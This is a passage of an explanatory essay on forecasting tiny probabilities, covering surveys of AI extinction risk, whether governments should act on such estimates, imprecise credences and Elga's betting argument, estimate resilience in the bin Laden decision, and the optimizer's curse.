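Yudkowsky admits that his own attitudes toward the risk from the Large Hadron Collider are inconsistent. He would be much more alarmed by a lottery machine with a 1 in a million chance of destroying the world than he is by the collider, which suggests he thinks the collider's chance is lower than that. But he doubts that he could make a million statements as well supported as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which suggests he thinks the chance is higher. He doesn't know how to resolve this, but he refuses to adjust either view just to make them agree. He compares doing so to scribbling on two maps until they match.

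People can be justifiably confident at these odds. Someone who says of each ticket in a million-ticket lottery with one winner that it won't win will be wrong exactly once, and they know this because they know how the lottery works. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about how often physicists' safety arguments are wrong.

Some of the inconsistency may also come from the word "alarmed". A machine built to have a chance of ending the world is frightening partly because somebody built it and might run it again. Like betting prices, the strength of people's reactions to a risk depends on more than how likely they think it is.

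### What experience can check

Suppose someone claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 safety arguments of this quality are wrong. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance that n independent arguments would all be right is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. So to support the claim at 95% confidence, researchers would have to check about 3,000 independent arguments and find none wrong. To support a claim of "below 1 in a million", they would have to check about 3 million. Researchers also couldn't count failures that ended the world, because nobody would survive to record them.

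People who exaggerate small risks are easier to catch. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and her figure is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens, so seeing none happen is evidence that her figure was too high.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more pessimistic in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million questions to tell the two apart by their logarithmic scores, and about a trillion by their Brier scores. They conclude that nobody can detect this kind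 of exaggeration.

Their figures, however, are for two forecasters who answer different questions, so luck with the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. The forecasters would disagree only about the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1%, so a test could be limited to those. Collecting a thousand outcomes for rare events is difficult but possible. It is harder to find out whether skill at judging rare accidents or political upheavals carries over to something that has never happened.

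The frequency of smaller events can sometimes be used to estimate the probability of a much larger one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger asteroids strike. Ord and colleagues recommend the same check wherever a risk model also predicts smaller, more common disasters. But the method only works if the same process produces both the small events and the large one. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a minute risk of extinction. But that trend would describe today's technology, and people are worried about what may come later.

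A forecaster's long-range record can also help, but only on similar subjects. The study *Long range subjective probability* scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to the largest dangers, because feedback is slow and short-term substitutes for the long-term questions are hard to find.

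### Two per cent or one in 30 million

People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had four months to persuade each other, but neither materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

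The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median answer was 2%, between those of the two groups. It then asked them again, this time for odds of "1 in X", and gave them examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Human extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples |
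|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second answers are more than half a million times lower. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government that used the first figure would treat AI as an emergency, while one that used the second might give it very low priority.

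The institute introduced the odds format and the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which of them caused the change. A follow-up suggests it was the examples. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains that after his team removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. People may use 1% or 2% in the same way on a percentage scale. Karger mentions that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

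Examples can improve an estimate when people know something relevant. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000. One success proves little, but researchers can repeat this test with many causes of death to learn which way of asking works best. Karger's colleagues had begun such an experiment by 2024. They had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts, who may be harder to sway because most had already thought about the risks.

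### How the tournament's forecasters have done so far

The 2022 tournament also included short-term questions, so that forecasters would build up a track record. By September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

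Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy. For instance, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

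The experts were less surprised by AI's progress, but this is weak evidence that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. The four benchmarks were all affected by the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. The institute also found essentially no correlation between each person's short-term accuracy and their long-term estimate of the risk of extinction.

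### Whether governments should use estimates of AI extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A state that restricts what people may do with AI owes them a justification, and a probability can't justify a restriction without evidence behind it. An insurer can justify a figure by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can use well-tested physics. Estimates of extinction from AI have neither kind of support. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species and to the Industrial Revolution, but these comparisons don't show whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it.

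That leaves the judgement of the forecasters, who disagree widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations, they found the same kind of speculation anyone might offer. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. If forecasters always favoured the incumbent, we would find out after a few elections, but there will be no similar record of outcomes to reveal a shared bias about extinction.

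In a 2024 Astral Codex Ten post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to events that don't repeat. An engineer might say it is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though only the second would require new laws of physics. Numbers can express the difference. When a team of good forecasters gives a political event a 17% chance, an oil trader who relies on that figure will do better in the long run than one who picks a number at random. Alexander therefore sees no reason to call the figure anything other than a probability.

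He concedes that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly, but argues that they know more than they think. They can start with a low probability because most technologies have not destroyed the world, then raise it because AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Stating the result as a percentage lets others compare their conclusions. His own figure is 20% by 2100. He adds that when somebody cites the 20% estimate of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, listeners learn that a well-informed person found some arguments convincing. They can then go and read those arguments, which the estimate doesn't replace.

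If someone knows nothing about an event, the probability they give it depends on how they divide the possibilities. This casts doubt on Alexander's claim that somebody who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If they listed extinction, a lesser disaster, no great change and a golden age, and treated them as equally likely, they would give extinction 25%.

The two essays conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to private or academic forecasts. Alexander shows that a figure for AI extinction is meaningful, but his evidence of accuracy comes from subjects on which forecasters have a record. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasts make people accountable, because others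 can see who has been right about AI progress. A record of being right is a good reason to trust someone's next forecast of AI progress, but the tournament gives little reason to extend that trust to their estimate of extinction.

A government can't avoid judging the risk, however, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that officials often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgements, and compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible, but the reader thought policies should also do good if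 the risk is high.

Officials can get further by working out how large the risk would have to be to justify acting on it. Suppose a safety programme would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of extinction. If a life is worth $1 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and the programme would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 40,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both well above that threshold, so officials needn't decide between them. The public's 1 in 30 million is far below it, so it matters a great deal whether that answer is a real belief or a product of the survey.

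The weakest part of this calculation may be the assumption that the programme would halve the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that policymakers need to know what difference a policy would make, and they can't learn that from an overall probability of extinction. If a restriction would make things worse, a higher probability of extinction is a stronger reason to reject it. Carlsmith's six-step estimate is more useful here, because officials can ask which of the steps a policy would affect.

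Very large stakes can also make the size of the probability almost irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if people count every life that might ever exist as part of the loss, even a tiny chance of extinction will outweigh everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That reply depends on the claimed probabilities being sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute them.

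### Ten per cent within a decade

The dispute reached a wider public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that other prominent people had given similar figures for years, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance at 10% to 20%. But these figures are comparable only if they cover the same period. A 10% chance within ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance by 2100 is far less urgent.

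Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's job will take it for an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Hubinger said this was his personal view, but a headline can easily leave that out.

Using words instead of a number would not have removed the problem. In the same week, Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His reputation gives the warning as much authority as a number would have, but readers can't tell from that phrase whether he is more or less worried than Hubinger.

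If humanity survives until 2036, that will be only weak evidence that Hubinger was wrong, since he may think survival almost 90% likely. Someone who starts out thinking a 10% risk and no risk are equally likely should, after ten years of survival, still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of being right.

Evidence that arrives sooner may not settle much either. In a follow-up to its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. Rodriguez and Harris report that they expected the best question to close only about 1 percentage point of the gap. But when they considered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of AI disasters, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Much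 of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous. They might never have noticed this if one side had called the risk "serious" and the other "remote".

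## What a single number leaves out about the evidence

Suppose a coin has landed heads on 500 of its last 1,000 tosses, and a forecaster gives it a 50% chance of heads on the next one. He also gives each player a 50% chance of winning a tennis match between two people he has never heard of. The probabilities are the same, even though he has plenty of evidence about the coin and none about the players.

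The difference appears when he learns something new. Suppose he began by thinking every long-run rate of heads from 0% to 100% was equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Bayes' theorem gives a chance of (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2) for heads on the next toss. One more head would raise his figure for the coin from 50% to 50.05%. If he treats the tennis players the same way, one win would raise the winner's chance in their next match from 50% to 67%, and five wins in a row would raise it to 86%.

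The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. He wrote in 1921 that new evidence may make a claim more or less probable, but "something seems to have increased in either case" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). The probability expresses the balance of the evidence, or how far it favours one side. The balance can be even because there is no evidence or because strong evidence conflicts, as when one reliable witness says a coin favours heads and another says it favours tails.

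Keynes also thought that some probabilities have no number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes his remark that for matters such as the price of copper in twenty years, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". People who defend numbers for unrepeatable events, as Scott Alexander did in 2024, can reply that an investor in a copper mine has to act on some view of the price. But having to act doesn't give the investor more evidence.

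### Ellsberg's two urns

If the friend can bet only once and can't learn anything first, the weight of his evidence makes no difference to his expected winnings. A ticket with a 50% chance of paying £100 is worth £50 on average whether it is for the coin or the match, though many people would still rather bet on the coin.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, showed that no probability can fit this kind of preference. One urn holds 50 red marbles and 50 black ones. A second also holds red and black marbles, but in unknown proportions. A player wins a prize for drawing a particular colour. Many people will pay extra to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they need. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, an article on intelligence analysis, explain the contradiction:

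1. Someone who pays extra to draw from the first urn when they need red must think that the second gives red less than a 50% chance.
2. Someone who pays extra when they need black must think that the second gives black less than a 50% chance.
3. Every marble is red or black, so the two chances for the second urn must add up to 100%, and two numbers below 50% can't.

Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that preferring the first urn is a mistake. One argument for their view applies if the player may choose the colour. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever its mix. If 30% of its marbles are red, for example, the chance is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 50%. The player can therefore get the same chance from the second urn without paying extra for the first.

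But the preference may come from a sensible habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of having an advantage. A stranger who offers the friend a bet on the tennis match, for example, may well know the players. The encyclopedia also notes that some experiments have found Ellsberg's pattern to be less common than researchers usually assume.

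### Credences without a single value

Some philosophers think the problem is using one number to describe the person's belief. James Joyce, who gave the accuracy argument for coherence, has argued that people should respond to thin or ambiguous evidence with a set of probabilities. The set contains the probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. For the tested coin, these are all close to 50%, while for the tennis match they may range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

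This removes the contradiction in Ellsberg's case. A cautious person may judge each bet by the most pessimistic member of the committee. For a bet on red, that member thinks the second urn has few red marbles, and for a bet on black, a different member thinks it has few black ones. The person therefore prefers the first urn both times without holding conflicting probabilities.

The couple who would buy a ticket at £50 and sell it only at £70 may simply have been unable to tell more exactly how they felt. Joyce's claim is stronger, because it applies even to someone with perfect self-knowledge and unlimited computing power. Elga argues against this view, but first illustrates its appeal with an example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An estimate of 54% for the chance that the next object will be toothpaste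 seems no better than 18% or 91%, and thinking harder wouldn't help anybody choose between them.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that people with a range of credences have no good way to decide what to do. Suppose somebody's credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%, and that this person cares only about money. A bookmaker offers two bets, one straight after the other:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
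- **Bet B** wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The person knows in advance that both bets are coming and won't change their mind about the rain in between.
2. Taking both bets gains $5 whatever the weather, and refusing both gains nothing, so a rational person won't refuse both.
3. Someone with a single credence never refuses both. Bet A looks good if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one of them always does.
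4. At credences from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. It therefore seems reasonable to refuse either bet, and so to refuse both.
5. Anyone who defends ranges needs a rule that forbids refusing both, and Elga thinks there isn't a good one.

He considers several candidates. One is that people bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to them, but it is hard to see how evidence that can't justify a precise credence could justify a precise price.

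Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow the person's probability range to between 60% and 80%, which would make Bet B attractive. But if choices changed probabilities in this way, people who put on a raincoat would become more confident that it will rain, although their choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.

A third possibility is that anyone who refuses Bet A must plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that once Bet A is gone, Bet B offers the same money on the same terms as if Bet A had never existed. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

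### Replies to Elga

One reply is that a rational person may refuse both bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted this, and Elga admits he has no further argument against it. Instead, he asks readers to picture someone who knows both bets are coming, wants only money and still refuses both, giving up a guaranteed $5. It is hard not to think this person has made a mistake.

Another reply is that people should look ahead and choose the option whose worst expected result, across the whole range, is best. Someone who has refused Bet A will also refuse Bet B, because its worst expected result is a loss of $7.50, and will end up with nothing. Someone who has accepted Bet A will also accept Bet B, because it turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. A person who foresees this will accept Bet A. Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument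 does not defeat this rule.

Oddly, people who follow the rule will sometimes pay to avoid learning something. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White can show how. Suppose a friend knows the answer to an obscure yes-or-no question. He writes the right answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the wrong answer on the tails side, hiding which side is which. He tosses it, and it lands with "yes" facing up. The coin has landed heads if "yes" is the right answer and tails if it isn't, so the chance of heads is now the chance that the answer is "yes". Someone whose credence in "yes" runs from 0% to 100% will find that their credence in heads has spread from 50% to that same range. The same would have happened if "no" had landed facing up. Philosophers call this spreading dilation.

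Suppose this person can win $15 if the coin is heads or lose $10 if it is tails. Before seeing the coin, they value the bet at $2.50 and would take it. After seeing it, their worst expected result is a loss of $10, so they would refuse. If they can decide only after the toss, they should be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look.

Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, follows the philosopher Sarah Moss in thinking that no special rule is needed. People can have imprecise credences and still accept a precise number to act on. Suppose the couple think the chance that the builder will be late is somewhere between 30% and 50%. Giving up the flat then has an expected cost of £1,200 to £2,000, compared with £1,500 for keeping it, so the range doesn't determine which option is cheaper. They could accept 40% for this decision and keep the flat, without pretending that the evidence supports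 40% over 35%.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes another rule that handles Elga's two bets, but also presents a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve. Carr (2019) defends precise credences and thinks people with thin evidence should instead be uncertain about which credence is right. Grilo (2026) still endorses Elga's conclusion in a forum post from July. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs could be imprecise even if there were no good rule for acting on a range.

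A range of 0–100% also makes learning impossible. Suppose some evidence is four times as probable if a claim is true as if it is false. It would move a range of 10–80% to about 31–94%. But it would leave a range of 0–100% unchanged, because each possible final credence has a starting credence that leads to it. So someone who responds to the tennis match with a range of 0–100% could watch one player win fifty times and still have the same range.

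### Saying how far a number might move

People who prefer a single number can express the weight of their evidence by saying how resilient the number is, meaning how little they expect new evidence to change it. The friend's 50% for the coin is more resilient than his 50% for the tennis match.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends stating both a best guess and how much it would be likely to change with more thought. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 shouldn't replace it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", because that removes information. They could say "0.37" and add that an hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two. This also answers the objection that 0.37 is falsely precise, since people who hear how much the estimate might change are unlikely to mistake it for a measurement.

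Resilience can change what people should do. Suppose the couple think there is a 50% chance that the builder will be late. If they have already spoken to his suppliers and previous customers, they may expect another week of research to leave that estimate unchanged. If they have spoken to nobody, they may expect a week of research to move it to about 20% or about 80%, each equally likely. As before, keeping the flat costs £1,500, and giving it up costs £4,000 if he is late.

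| | 50%, expected to stay there | 50%, expected to move to 20% or 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Decide today | Keep the flat: £1,500 | Keep the flat: £1,500 |
| Decide after a week's research | Keep the flat: £1,500 | Keep it at 80%, give it up at 20%: £1,150 on average |

At 20%, giving up the flat has an expected cost of £800, and the average of £800 and £1,500 is £1,150. The research is therefore worth up to £350 in the second case and nothing in the first. It would also be worth nothing if it could move the couple's estimate only to 45% or 55%, because they would keep the flat either way.

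The probability people hold now must equal the average of those they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If the couple thought a week's research was equally likely to take them to 60% or 80%, they should already say 70%.

An estimate can be resilient even when the evidence behind it has little weight. If the builder's suppliers won't answer the phone and he has no previous customers, the couple have almost no evidence for their 50%, but they are still unlikely to revise it before they have to decide. People who say how resilient an estimate is therefore have to specify how much time or effort they have in mind. They are also guessing, though they can check their guesses by recording how far their estimates move.

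The couple could instead tell their friend "20–80%", but he wouldn't know whether they disagreed with each other, had no single credence or were predicting where their research would lead. He would also have to work out which number to use today. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range always implies a single number when a decision can't wait. Someone who thinks 40% and 80% equally plausible should act on 60%, and someone who finds 80% twice as plausible should act on 67%. Joyce could answer that evidence too thin to justify a probability may also be too thin to show how plausible each end of the range is.

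Their argument applies only to ranges of probabilities, not to ranges of quantities. If analysts think a country has between 10 and 50 nuclear weapons, they shouldn't reduce this to 30, because 10 weapons and 50 weapons are different situations and a government has to prepare for both.

### The search for bin Laden

In the spring of 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Intelligence officers had followed his suspected former courier there. At a meeting in March, according to an account that Friedman and Zeckhauser cite, the leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the deputy director of intelligence, said 60%. Most people put it at about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or even 30%. President Obama later complained of getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

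Friedman and Zeckhauser average four of the estimates, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, and get 69%. They think the lowest should count for less because it came from a "Red Team" told to be sceptical. Without it, the average is 78%. Obama concluded that the odds were about 50–50, and Friedman said in a 2014 WUSF radio interview that this implicitly gave the most weight to the least credible estimates. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that Obama was estimating the odds. On that reading, "50–50" was closer to an admission that he had to decide without knowing.

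Averaging made sense here because, as Morell recalled, everybody was looking at the same intelligence. Their estimates differed because of their past experience, and Morell's included the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. When people have separate evidence, as with the builder and his plasterer, an average can be far too low. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance of a war and move to 30% and 40% after separate discoveries. If the discoveries are independent given either outcome, Bayes' theorem puts the chance at 84%.

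Obama also had to decide whether to wait for more intelligence, and the range of estimates couldn't help him with that. A separate rating of the analysts' confidence might have, but Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision makers often struggle to say what "confidence" means. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* gives an example from an intelligence estimate on Iran. Its writers judged "with high confidence" that the country couldn't produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015, but didn't say how likely that was.

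Even a clear rating of the evidence might not have helped. By April 2011, the agencies may have tried nearly every way to learn about the compound. In that case, analysts could have had low confidence in their estimate and still expected it not to change. In their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report an estimate's "responsiveness", the opposite of resilience. They give three imaginary reports that Obama could have received, all with the chance at 70%.

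To see how much the difference matters, suppose a raid is worth launching only if the chance is above 60%, and each point above that adds one unit of value. At 70%, a raid today is worth 10 units.

| What analysts expect to believe in a month | Average value of deciding then |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 10 |
| 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) | 15 |
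| 70% (an even chance), 100% (35%) or 0% (15%) | 19 |

Waiting gains nothing in the first case and nearly doubles the value in the third. Obama had to weigh any such gain against the danger that bin Laden would notice the surveillance, a comparison that a president who heard only "70%" could not have made. In the third case, the raid should go ahead at once if the chance that the people in the compound will leave within the month is more than about 47%.

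### When the best option has the weakest evidence

People comparing options can also go wrong by ignoring how much evidence is behind each number. Suppose one builder has finished all three of his jobs on time, and another has finished 45 out of 50. Their records are 100% and 90%. But under Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to each record, the first builder's chance of finishing the next job on time is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and the second's is 46 ÷ 52, or about 88%.

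This is a form of the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest estimate to be too high, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006. Rougher estimates have larger errors, so they are especially likely to be the highest.

Suppose a donor scores charitable projects on a scale where their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One project scores 4 in careful trials, with a typical error of 1. Another scores 6 based on a rough guess, with a typical error of 3. If the errors also follow a bell curve, then by Bayes' theorem the best estimate of each project's true value is its score divided by 1 plus the square of its typical error.

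| Score | Typical error | Divide by | Best estimate of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

On the donor's best estimate, the project with the lower score is more than three times as good. With such rough guesses, about 1 project in 35 would score 6 or more, mostly by luck, while only about 1 in 430 would score 4 or more in the careful trials. If both scores were equally reliable, as in the last row, the donor should still expect both projects to do less well than their scores, but the project with the higher score would remain the better choice. Aird likewise argues that the curse is a reason to choose differently only if the leading estimate is more uncertain than the others.

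The writer Chris Smith, whom Aird quotes, doubts that such adjustments solve the problem. He thinks people who treat hunches about poorly understood situations as well-grounded probabilities wrongly come to believe their method is reliable. Calling the correction "Bayesian" makes this worse by suggesting a general mathematical procedure for critical thinking. In the donor's case, the estimates of the spread of true values and of the typical errors may also be hunches.

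Smith accepts that informal judgement is subject to the same curse, but suggests that looking at a question from several angles may reduce it. Aird replies that people can do this with numbers too, by building several models with different assumptions.

The donor can also test how much her hunches affect the choice. The project with the careful estimate stays ahead unless the standard deviation of the true values is above about 3.9, nearly four times what she assumed. The choice is more sensitive to a mistake about the rough guess. If the typical error of that guess is below about 1.4 instead of 3, the second project is better. So before she gives money, she should find out how the person who made the guess arrived at it.
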